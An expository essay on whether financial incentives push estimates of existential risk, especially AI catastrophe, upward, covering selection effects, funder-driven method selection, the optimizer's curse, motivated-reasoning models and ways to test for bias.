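# Whether financial incentives in a funded cause push its risk estimates upward, and how that can be checked

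## The claim that funding raises risk estimates

Some harms, such as a pandemic that ends civilisation or the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), are too rare or too new for anyone to count how often they happen. Donors, governments and companies pay people to work on preventing them because the harm looks serious. A field of this kind is a funded cause. Its workers also supply many of the estimates of how probable the harm is, and those estimates influence whether the funding continues. Critics suspect that this arrangement pushes the estimates upward.

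Research on AI catastrophe attracts this suspicion most often today. The field's slang for the disputed number is p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Definitions and time limits vary between speakers. In December 2010, in a LessWrong forum thread called *Best career models for doing research?*, a programmer who had apparently coined the term the year before made the case in four steps. Organisations that warn of doom form when the world seems to be at risk. They attract the people with the highest estimates. Like all organisations, they try to grow. Since donors give in proportion to the perceived probability of doom, the organisations will promote a high one. The programmer allowed that they might still do good, but thought them a bad place to go for the actual number.

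A defender replied that the staff could earn perhaps five times as much elsewhere, and that believing in AI doom did not raise anyone's social standing. This is a fair answer to the claim that people join the field out of greed, but a weaker one to the claim that people come to see the danger as larger once their income depends on the work.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing inflation, error and lying. An estimate is inflated when it is higher than the estimator's evidence supports. A doctor whose evidence supports a 2% risk, but who tells the patient 10%, has inflated the risk even if the patient later falls ill. Error is a gap between an estimate and the truth, and a careful person with little data will make errors in both directions. Lying means stating a number one does not believe. A person can inflate without lying, and the version of the claim worth taking seriously is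 that most people who inflate believe their estimates. A high estimate may also result from honest updating, which means changing a probability only as far as new evidence warrants.

### From probability to payroll

The value of work to prevent a catastrophe is the probability of the catastrophe, times the stakes, times the share of the risk that the work removes. Donors who want to do the most good give more where that product is larger, and their donations pay the salaries of people who work in the cause. The probability is the easiest of the three terms to inflate, because nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened, so no measurement will show that an estimate is too high.

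Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and a $10 million programme reduces the risk of it by 0.001% of its current level. If the risk is 1%, the expected death toll is 80 million and the programme saves 800 expected lives, at $12,500 each. If the risk is 10%, the same programme saves 8,000 expected lives, at $1,250 each. *Our Top Charities*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives an average cost per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets, with its other two programmes in between. So a donor would save more expected lives by buying nets if the risk is 1%, and by funding the programme if it is 10%. The programme becomes the better choice at a risk between 2.3% and 3.6%, depending on which charity it is compared with. Few people would claim they can tell a 2% chance of an unprecedented catastrophe from a 4% chance.

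Some large donors do make such comparisons. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, expected its 2026 gifts to bring the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's next-best grants roughly level with its own funding bar, the minimum return it requires from a grant.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why estimates of the probability can vary so much. Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question. For car accidents, the choice of past data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to estimate because people can reasonably disagree about what they resemble. No reference class is ever clearly correct, and in practice the analyst chooses one by intuition.

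A calculation about engineered pandemics illustrates how much room that leaves. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie imagined spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that this would remove 1% of the biological risk and that humanity would otherwise continue at 10 billion people for a million years. They estimated the frequency of extinction-level biological disasters in three ways, with results ranging from 0.02 per century down to 1.6 in a million. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) recounts that, with every other term unchanged, the cost of saving a year of life ran from about 12 cents at the highest estimate to $1,600 at the lowest.

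A weakness of this argument is that the 1% was also an assumption. The share of a risk that a programme removes is at least as hard to measure as the risk itself, so an organisation could exaggerate its own usefulness instead of the probability. Exaggerating the probability may be more tempting because one high figure helps every organisation in the field, whereas each must argue for its own share in front of rivals.

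Financial incentives can also push risk estimates down, since a company that sells AI does better if the public thinks AI is safe. Someone who attributes high estimates to salaries and low estimates to profits can explain any estimate this way, but still can't tell which ones go beyond the evidence.

### Why inflate at all?

The worked example counted only people alive today. Many people who worry about existential catastrophe also count everyone who might live later, which makes even a small reduction in risk worth far more. Thorstad cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated in 2013 that an Earth with a steady population of one billion for another billion years would hold 10^16 future lives. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who argue for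 giving the far future priority, put the expected cost of early asteroid tracking at fourteen cents per life.

With Bostrom's figure, the $10 million programme is worth funding even if the risk is only one in a million. It would save 100,000 expected lives at $100 each, making it 55 times as cost-effective as malaria nets. Nobody therefore needs to inflate a risk estimate from 1% to 10% to justify the programme, and a high estimate only invites ridicule.

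That objection works if donors multiply the probability by the stakes. Many do not, at least when the probability is very small. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert describe "fanatical" decision theories, under which people should accept any finite loss for an infinitesimal chance of an infinite payoff. Many philosophers have tried to avoid this conclusion, and Thorstad lists several proposals, including refusing low-probability gambles for vast gains and building in an aversion to risk or ambiguity. Governments seldom discuss the matter in those terms, but a minister who hears "one in a million" is likely to dismiss the risk. Such a funder considers the stakes only if the probability passes some threshold, which gives those seeking funding a financial incentive to get the estimate above it.

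Even donors who accept astronomical stakes care how large the risk estimate is. In 2022 Nick Beckstead worked at the Future Fund, a philanthropy funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He estimated that if AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its future through loss of control of AI. The fund offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. Beckstead wrote that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

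On Bostrom's arithmetic, the stakes are so large that the gap between 7% and 15% barely matters. It probably mattered to the fund because the fund was choosing among several catastrophes with the same enormous stakes. The stakes then cancel out of the comparison, leaving only the probabilities and the share of each risk that funding would remove. A field that works on AI is competing with one that works on pandemics, rather than with malaria nets, and in that competition a risk estimate twice as high is an advantage.

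The contest is also some evidence against the simple incentive story, because the fund offered as much for a lower figure as for a higher one. FTX then went bankrupt, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. Open Philanthropy ran its own contest, which drew 135 submissions, and gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament report it valued as a challenge to the worldview behind its AI grants. At least some donors, then, will pay for work that disputes their views.

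### Background risk

David Thorstad showed in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that when future people are counted, a higher risk often doesn't make prevention more valuable. Most people assume that it does, and Vanderbilt University's article about him, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), describes pessimism as the usual way to argue for work on reducing existential risk.

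His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century of human life the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

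Now let a programme remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries alone. The chance of getting through this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, a gain of fr. If humanity does get through, it has the value of this century plus the expected value of the rest, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. So the programme is worth

fr × v/r = fv,

and r has dropped out. A high risk gives the programme more to remove, but it also shortens the future that the programme saves, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. If the programme removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, the pessimist does worse still: a tenth of a point off a 0.2% risk is worth a hundred times as much as a tenth of a point off a 20% risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a related conclusion from economics. They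 treat extinction risk as a source of impatience, and find that acknowledging the risk reduces the incentive to prevent it.

A fundraiser who faced a donor of this kind would gain nothing by declaring that every century is dangerous. The profitable claim is that the danger lies in the present and will soon pass. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a low level, the programme is worth roughly

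f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × (the value of a safe future).

If the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period, *High risk, low reward* gives the following values for removing a tenth of this century's risk, in units of one century of human life.

| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
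| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Under the formula, the effect of a higher r depends on how long the peril lasts. If it lasts a single century, raising r always makes the programme look more valuable. If it lasts N centuries, the programme's value peaks at a risk of 1/N per century. A fundraiser who expected ten dangerous centuries would therefore make the strongest case with an estimate of 10% per century.

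How far this removes the incentive depends on the donor. A donor who counts only people now alive gives no weight to the length of the future, so nothing cancels and the worked example with its $12,500 and $1,250 still holds. The cancellation also doesn't fully remove a single field's incentive to raise its own risk estimate. The biosecurity model in Thorstad's *Three mistakes* implies that removing a fraction f of one risk b, out of a total r, is worth f × (b/r) × v, so the value depends on the field's share of the total risk. If other risks add up to 10%, a field that raises its own estimate from 1% to 10% increases its share from about 9% to 50%, and its work looks five and a half times as valuable. The field would also gain if other risks looked smaller. All of this assumes that donors understand how the value is calculated. If they share the common assumption that Thorstad set out to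 refute, they will reward a high estimate whether or not it makes the work more valuable.

Claims about AI risk tend to take the time-of-perils form even without financial incentives. People who fear AI mostly place the danger in one transition, and some hold that a well-designed AI would afterwards protect humanity from all other threats. Thorstad sets that argument aside as too large for the paper, and it may be correct. But donors who count the far future also have the most reason to reward claims of this form, so we can't tell from the form alone whether money influenced them.

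### An insider's version

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and many of its donors and workers have turned to the risk of existential catastrophe. Pierson and Gibert report that its major funder increased grants on global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022. In 2021 Linch Zhang, who worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation inside the movement, argued in a critique that motivated reasoning was probably common in the movement. Zhang described the critique as "half-baked at best".

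High risk estimates can reach the public in three ways, all of which Zhang's essay touches on. The first is selection of people, in which those who already hold high estimates join a field or win jobs in it. The second is motivated estimation, in which a person arrives at an estimate partly because it is welcome or profitable, usually without noticing. The third is selective reporting, in which people publish or repeat the results and arguments that favour one conclusion more often than the rest.

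Zhang's example of selection came from a friend in cryptocurrency trading, who said that most start-ups in that business make sense only if bitcoin rises at least fivefold, so the people who work in them are the ones who expect it to. The better example, of motivated estimation, is a consultant who wrote a cost-effectiveness study for a company with a new medical device. The company paid him well and never pressured him. When he reread the study a decade later, he found that he had made nearly every choice slightly in the device's favour. Each choice was reasonable on its own, so the reviewers did not notice that his "base case" was really a best case.

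Zhang thought effective altruism was especially vulnerable to motivated reasoning, because its members often have strong reasons to favour an answer before they investigate, and they rarely get feedback when they are wrong. Zhang proposed checking which way the mistakes found by critics lean. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, but motivated reasoning should skew them toward the conclusion an organisation wanted. If so, re-examination should usually lower the organisation's estimated impact.

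The cases Zhang collected mostly fit Zhang's argument. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had counted people whose plans it believed it had changed, but when an outside analyst asked some of them more detailed questions, several gave the charity a much smaller role than it had given itself. An outside review of ALLFED, a charity that prepares for global food shortages, produced lower estimates than ALLFED's own. But the reviewer pointed out that the lower estimate was still large, and that ALLFED was criticised mainly because it had published a number at all. Zhang also admitted that charities which really were unusually effective might produce much the same evidence. These cases also concern how much good an organisation does, the usefulness term in the product, and none of them shows anybody raising an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

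A year later, Zhang criticised the essay on three grounds. It treated effective altruists as one group, although a small core makes the decisions that matter and had produced few of the analyses the essay attacked. It focused on what people did, when the movement's worse failing was arguably what it left undone. And Zhang knew of no decision that had improved because of it. Some readers thought the last point too harsh, since authors rarely hear about small changes of mind. Zhang stood by the first two criticisms but added that the core's reasoning was mostly private, which made it very hard to criticise.

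## How estimates can rise without anyone lying

The people in a field can give far higher risk estimates than everyone else even if none of them has ever changed their mind. Suppose 1,000 people have thought honestly about some catastrophe, and their median estimate of the risk is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that their odds follow a log-normal distribution (the logarithms form a bell curve) with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, so about two-thirds of them put the risk between 0.1% and 9%. If everyone whose estimate is above 10% finds the risk alarming enough to work on, and nobody else does, about 150 people join the field, and their median estimate is about 22%.

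A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which is 11 times the median odds. That is 1.04 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, and about 15% of people are above that point. Half of them are also above 1.44 standard deviations, which corresponds to odds of about 28 to 99.

The size of the effect depends on how much people disagreed to begin with and how high an estimate they need before they join. If the standard deviation were a factor of three instead of ten, only about 15 of the 1,000 would join, and their median estimate would be 13%. If it stayed at a factor of ten but people joined only above 25%, about 64 would join, and their median estimate would be 42%.

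Nobody in this example has inflated their estimate, and a survey of the field would report its members' views accurately. But 22% is not the typical view of everyone who has looked into the question. The 150 who joined the field may still be right, and if they joined because they understood the problem better than the other 850, their estimate is the better one to trust. But if all 1,000 had the same evidence and their estimates differed only by chance, those who joined are mostly people who happened to overestimate the risk.

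A group's average risk estimate can also rise because doubters leave. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) points out in *Motivation gaps* that as AI risk takes up more of effective altruism, members who doubt that risk have less reason to stay. Someone who cares about global health can take a job at a global health agency, where all the money goes to global health. Once the doubters leave, the average no longer includes their estimates.

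### Funders who choose between methods

A donor can shift a whole field by funding some honest researchers and not others. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this industrial selection, and its main case is a disaster in heart medicine.

Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppressed them would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could also make the irregularities worse. The Harvard researchers tested the drugs by counting deaths, which takes years. Drug companies funded two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and a man named Winkle, who counted irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth still believed what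 he had believed before the companies paid him. With their money, researchers like him published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the US drug regulator's advisory panels. Counting irregular heartbeats became the default method, even for researchers who took no industry money. A large randomised trial eventually showed that the drugs increased deaths. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

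To rule out the possibility that money had unconsciously influenced the researchers, Holman and Bruner simulated researchers whom money could not influence. Twenty of them compare a drug with no treatment. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it. In each round, every researcher tests whichever option currently looks better to them, shares the results with the others, and updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Each researcher's method of measuring recovery makes an option look somewhat better or worse than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies a colleague's method, most likely that of someone who runs many trials.

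Industry then pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method favors the drug by more than a set margin. These payments made the group less likely to settle on the better option, and larger payments reduced the chance further. When all the researchers used the same method, the money had no such effect, because industry had no reason to fund one researcher over another.

Holman and Bruner tested an obvious remedy by adding to their model an independent agency that funded the most productive researchers. The group's accuracy fell further, because industry money had helped make those researchers productive. The agency improved accuracy only when it ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity.

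In a funded cause, funding would favor methods that produce high estimates of risk. Some researchers might estimate the danger of AI from the record of earlier technologies, and others from what happened to animals once humans became cleverer than them. Both groups could be sincere. A donor who already thinks the danger is large will probably find the second group more insightful, and will fund it without any wish to distort the answer.

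The simulation proves that this can happen, but not how often it does, because Holman and Bruner chose the rules, including the one that makes newcomers copy productive colleagues. The heart drugs are better evidence, though they are only one case. A trial that counted deaths settled the question about the drugs, and many of the researchers industry had funded helped lead it, but research on extinction can't be settled by such a trial.

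### The best-looking of many guesses

Donors choose between causes as well as between researchers, and the estimate for the cause that looks best tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why, using an example with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with a random error that is as likely to be high as low and has a standard deviation of one. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average. Each estimate was unbiased, but an option was more likely to be picked if its error was upward.

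The curse weakens when the options' true values are further apart, because an error is then less likely to make a poor option look better than a good one. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) puts the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values lie one unit apart and 0.21 when they lie two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05.

Uneven evidence makes this overestimation worse. In titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you*, a simulated donor ranks 30 charities by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The charities' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 lives for the 15 charities with good evidence and 200 for the 15 speculative ones. The speculative charities are no better on average, yet one of them ranked first in 93% of runs. A donor who ignored them saved nearly twice as many lives as one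 who included them. So a donor who ranks causes by estimated value will tend to fund those with the vaguest evidence, and to do so because someone has overestimated them.

The remedy is to combine the estimate with what one would have believed without it, known as a prior. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made the case for doing so in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is an average of the two figures, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

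corrected estimate = (prior/σₚ² + estimate/σₑ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₑ²),

where σₚ is the standard deviation of the prior and σₑ that of the error.

Suppose the prior for titotal's charities is that they do nothing. If an analyst estimates that a well-evidenced charity saves 250 lives, the formula multiplies this by 0.8, giving 200. For a speculative charity with the same estimate, the formula multiplies by 0.2, giving 50. The speculative charity therefore needs an initial estimate four times as high to get the same adjusted figure.

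Karnofsky was partly answering people who told GiveWell that charities working against human extinction must be the best, since any imaginable chance of success would justify them. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and someone claims that an action is worth X, but so roughly that the error also has a standard deviation of X. The formula gives

X/(X² + 1).

A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Past a certain point, larger claims count for less. That result depends on assuming that true values follow a bell curve, which makes enormous ones almost impossible from the outset. If a few causes are thousands of times better than the rest, both the curse and the correction shrink. Nobody has a record of true values that would show whether this is so. Karnofsky admitted that it was unclear even which average to use as the prior for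 a charity, and he had more confidence in the intuition than in the framework.

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), titotal applied the curse to catastrophes. An imaginary analyst ranked 100 threats to humanity, with about a third of the estimates too high or too low by a factor of more than 100. In the median run, the estimate for the top-ranked threat was 60,000 times its true probability. With ten threats instead of 100, the top estimate was still about a thousand times too high. Even when the analyst underestimated the threats by a factor of 1,000 on average, the top estimate was at least ten times too high.

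One reader objected that titotal's choice of numbers fully explained the result, because the true risks barely differed while the errors were huge. In reply, titotal posted a rerun with more varied threats and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold. But titotal's assumptions almost rule out large risks. The lowest true probability is one in ten million, and probabilities ten times higher are ten times rarer, so the chance that any of the 100 threats exceeds 1% is about one in a thousand. Someone with specific reasons to put a threat above 1% will reject those assumptions. And if a threat really has a 1% chance of ending humanity, nobody can overestimate it by more than a factor of 100, because no probability exceeds 100%.

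Another reader argued that several people identified the danger from AI independently, often long before anyone ranked it against other threats. If so, the curse explains less, because separate estimators are unlikely to make the same random error. In titotal's view, the groups that study existential risk are so closely connected that one early overestimate could have spread through all of them. The 60,000 figure is therefore poor evidence about any actual threat. Still, ranking very uncertain threats can produce a large overestimate for the top-ranked one even if no single estimate is biased, and titotal found no sign that people who estimate existential risks correct for this. GiveWell makes a related correction for weak evidence when it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because that estimate rests largely on one experiment.

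### Sceptics who lose interest

*Motivation gaps* explains how motivation affects which arguments reach readers. People who believe that AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to write careful papers, answer objections and raise money for staff, while people who don't believe it lack that reason and usually have more pressing things to do. By titotal's account, AI safety had about half a billion dollars in funding and hundreds of full-time employees as of 2024, while almost no organisation existed to argue the other side. The few sceptics who wrote about it tended to do so in anger or for laughs. A newcomer comparing the two sides would find polished professionals on one and insults on the other, whether or not the danger was real.

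Suppose there are ten good arguments for a danger and ten against, each strong enough to multiply or divide the odds by 1.5. All twenty together would leave the odds unchanged. But believers have written up eight of theirs and sceptics only four, so a reader who starts at 1% and weighs every published argument fairly ends at about 5%. This is selective reporting, even though the reader and the writers were all honest and nobody suppressed anything.

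An imbalance of effort does not show which side is wrong. The scientists who warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated than the people who were unconcerned, and the scientists were right. The gap in effort can also close, as it did over climate change. Limits on emissions threatened the revenue of fossil fuel companies, which paid for well-produced scepticism. In 2024 titotal expected technology companies to do the same if AI regulation began to cost them money. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that some people already had an immense financial incentive to keep concerns about AI politically weak, though he allowed that careful argument might not be their best tactic.

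The commenter Larks doubted that motivation explains the difference in quality. On this view, the good work on both sides comes from people who care about the truth, and paying an angry critic would not make that critic rigorous. Even so, a careful person who finds a risk negligible is unlikely to spend years writing about it.

Readers may make the gap worse by responding more to hostile criticism than to careful criticism. According to titotal, a hostile article in *Time* magazine was widely discussed and drew several replies from effective altruists, while a rigorous paper by Thorstad against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself drew modest approval and a few comments. Critics who want a response therefore learn to be rude, which makes them easy to dismiss.

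### Beliefs that pay

Economists also have an account of how what people want can bias their judgement. They usually assume that people want accurate beliefs because these lead to better decisions. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) adds that people also value beliefs for themselves, because beliefs can give them hope, self-respect or a place in a group. People trade some accuracy for these benefits, usually without noticing. According to Bénabou's lecture *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (2014), such beliefs can be recognised because they resist evidence but respond to costs, benefits and stakes. An ordinary mistake, such as a slip in arithmetic, shouldn't get bigger when the person making it is paid more.

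Vague evidence leaves more room for this. A simple formula, which is not Bénabou and Tirole's own, shows how much. Let m be the estimate that the evidence supports, on a logarithmic scale of odds, and s the standard deviation of the uncertainty around it. Moving the belief up by one unit brings a benefit b. Moving it a distance d away from m has a cost of d²/(2s²), so the same departure is more uncomfortable when the evidence is precise. The person does best where the extra benefit equals the extra cost, at

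belief = m + b × s².

The drift grows with the square of the uncertainty, so the same reward moves a belief further when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the odds are measured in factors of ten, b is 0.5, and the starting risk is 1%. If the evidence fixes the odds to within about 26%, s is 0.1 and the belief rises to 1.01%. If the evidence fixes them only to within a factor of ten, s is 1 and the belief rises to about 3%.

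*Identity, Dignity, and Taboos*, by Bénabou and Tirole, presents a model of identity in which people invest more in a valued belief when information is scarce and when they already have more at stake, for instance in a career. A researcher who has spent ten years on a danger has more to lose by deciding that it is small than one who started last month. Many members of the effective altruism movement have jobs and friends through it, and titotal suggests that they may be unconsciously biased against concluding that "my heroes are foolish and all my friends should be fired".

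Under the same account, people also have reasons to hold low estimates. Most people would rather not believe that they and their children are likely to die in a catastrophe, and Bénabou and Tirole list reducing anxiety among the functions of beliefs. For someone who works on AI risk, a salary may raise the estimate while fear lowers it. The theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger, but it predicts that the estimate will rise when the salary starts, if nothing else changes. Experiments that randomly assign people a side can test that kind of prediction.

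### Honest reasons for a high estimate

Great uncertainty can justify an estimate above the middle guess. Suppose an engineer's middle guess is that a dam has a 1% chance of failing, but the true chance could easily be ten times higher or lower, following the same bell curve as the 1,000 people above. The probability to bet on is the average over all those possibilities, which is just under 6%. The high possibilities raise the average much more than the low ones reduce it, because a risk cannot fall below zero.

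The engineer may go higher still if a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm. Suppose underestimating the risk does nine times as much harm as overestimating it by the same amount. The least harmful figure to report is then one with a 90% chance of being too high, which is about 16% for this dam. Reporting 16% may be responsible, but that figure includes a safety margin and shouldn't be read as the probability of failure. If a donor treats it as the probability and multiplies it by the number of people living below the dam, the deaths count twice, once in the engineer's margin and again in the donor's calculation. The engineer could avoid this by reporting 6% and recommending an evacuation anyway.

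The same reasoning applies to a forecaster's reputation, but only if people survive the disaster to assign blame. The public may never forgive an official who failed to warn of a flood. If a forecaster fails to warn of human extinction, nobody will be left to blame them, but many people will remember a false alarm. Concern for reputation is therefore a reason to lower estimates of extinction risk.

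A further honest reason applies to very low estimates. When an expert calculates that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, that is the chance if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound and ¬A for its being flawed, so that

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A).

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the expert puts it at one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe still has only a one in a thousand chance if it is. The total probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

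One flaw in a thousand is a generous assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, though the calculations are simple and lives depend on them.

The three worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks to humanity, so the result may suit their field. The formula is valid regardless, because it follows from the rules of probability. It also limits how much a field can gain, since the possibility of a flaw can raise an estimate by no more than the flaw's probability. A one in a thousand chance of error cannot turn 1% into 10%. Ord and colleagues point out that the same doubt lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 90%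 chance of catastrophe but has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% without it, the estimate should be about 46%.

Karnofsky's correction follows the same logic. Both corrections pull an estimate toward what one would have believed without it, and they pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. The pull can go in either direction, upward for a calculated probability of one in a billion and downward for a spectacular claim. For AI, where the arguments are hard to check, the corrected estimate depends heavily on what someone would have believed without them, and people who disagree about the risk usually disagree about that too.

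Several of these mechanisms can operate in one field at the same time, but they leave different traces.

| Mechanism | What changes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of people | Who is in the field | Members held high estimates before they joined, and the estimates do not rise afterwards |
| Industrial selection | Which methods get money | Researchers keep their methods, but those whose methods give high estimates publish more and train more successors; no effect if all use one method |
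| Optimizer's curse | Which cause donors choose | Fresh, independent estimates of the top cause come out lower, especially if there were many candidates and the evidence was vague |
| Selective reporting | Which arguments people publish | Paying sceptics or neutral outsiders to write produces good arguments that nobody had published |
| Motivated estimation | What a person believes | Estimates rise after income or standing comes to depend on them, and rise most where evidence is vague |
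| Unequal costs of error | What a person reports | Public figures exceed the odds at which the same person would bet |
| Allowing for flawed arguments | How far a person trusts a calculation | Very low estimates rise, very high ones fall, and a small chance of error barely moves those in between |

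## What would tell honest updating from motivated estimation

If a researcher's estimate of a danger rises after she takes a job studying it, she may have learned something, or she may have come to prefer the higher figure. Nobody can tell which from her estimates alone. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the observational equivalence problem. They think it undermines most of the evidence that motivated reasoning explains why Americans disagree about the climate.

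Suppose Anna and Ben both want the truth and both put a risk at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. They then read a warning from a safety institute and a reassurance from an AI company. Anna trusts the institute much more than the company, so she multiplies the odds by 4 for the warning, divides them by 1.2 for the reassurance, and ends at 15%. Ben trusts the company much more than the institute, so he multiplies by 1.2 for the warning, divides by 4 for the reassurance, and ends at 1.6%. Both followed Bayes's rule, but someone who wanted the danger to be large could also have reached 15% by believing the warning and discounting the reassurance.

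Honest updating can also produce the usual signs of bias. People prefer news that agrees with them, but that may be because they think it is more accurate. Between 2010 and 2014 Democrats came to endorse more action on climate change and Republicans less, but the two sides were also listening to different leaders. Even moving away from the evidence is weak evidence of bias. In one experiment that Druckman and McGrath describe, Republicans read one of eight messages in which a former congressman called for government action on the climate, and three of the messages reduced their support for it. An honest reader could react that way, because it may be sensible to do the reverse of what a speaker recommends if he seems to be addressing people whose interests are opposed to yours.

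A foolish belief also doesn't show that the person holding it has a motive. People become more convinced of climate change on unusually warm days, whatever their politics, which suggests that they are updating sincerely on very poor evidence.

Most theories of motivated reasoning exist only in words, as Rigoli (2026) notes in *Bayes or Pascal?*, so it is hard to work out what they rule out. The political scientist Andrew Little put one into mathematics. In Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), a person settles on the conclusion that maximises

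log(probability of the conclusion, given the evidence) + value of holding it.

When the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the conclusion moves away from the honest one by the reward times the variance, as in the formula for rewarded beliefs. Little adds that the shift spreads to beliefs the person has no feelings about. Suppose a critic publishes a low estimate of some danger. A researcher who wants the danger to be large can keep her view more comfortably if she decides that the critic is biased. Her opinion of the critic shifts by the reward times the covariance between the two beliefs, a measure of how closely they are linked. If she was at first equally unsure about the danger, the critic's bias and the role of chance, her opinion of the critic moves half as far as her opinion of the danger.

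A year later she sincerely distrusts the critic. A psychologist who measured her trust then would record that distrust as a prior belief and find that she reasoned soundly from it.

*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) proves that the difficulty is general, at least for one natural way of modelling motives. For every person whose wishes affect their beliefs, there is a possible person with no such wishes, but different priors, who would hold the same beliefs whatever the evidence. Comparing how two groups respond to the same news therefore can't detect a motive, even over years. The common defence that a researcher's estimates fit Bayes's rule also doesn't show that her salary had no influence on them.

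An experimenter could separate motives from prior beliefs by assigning the motive at random, since random groups have the same priors on average. Druckman and McGrath describe one attempt, by Bolsen and colleagues, in which people read about a 2007 US energy law. Participants who expected to have to justify their position on the law judged it on its contents. The others backed the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. But some participants had been asked to justify their party affiliation, which may just have encouraged them to express support for their party. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that experiments need to manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

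Researchers can also calculate what an unbiased person would conclude and measure how far people's actual conclusions differ. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) did this for political beliefs in *Bayesian or biased?* and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to the unbiased answer. That somewhat eases the worry that clever researchers are better at fooling themselves. But the method can't be used on estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe, because nobody can calculate the unbiased answer.

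### Which messages people trust

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2022) found a way to detect motives without knowing the unbiased answer. He first asked people a factual question and had them give their median, the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their figure. The message came at random from either "True News", which sent only true messages, or "Fake News", which sent only false ones. The subjects had to judge which source had sent it.

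An honest updater learns nothing from the message. Let p be the probability, before reading it, that the source is True News. By naming a median, the subject has said that "higher" has a probability of ½ of being true. True News therefore sends "higher" with probability ½, and so does Fake News. By Bayes's rule,

P(True News | "higher") = (p × ½) / (p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½) = p.

The same holds for "lower". If people trust one message more than the other, they must have some reason other than the evidence.

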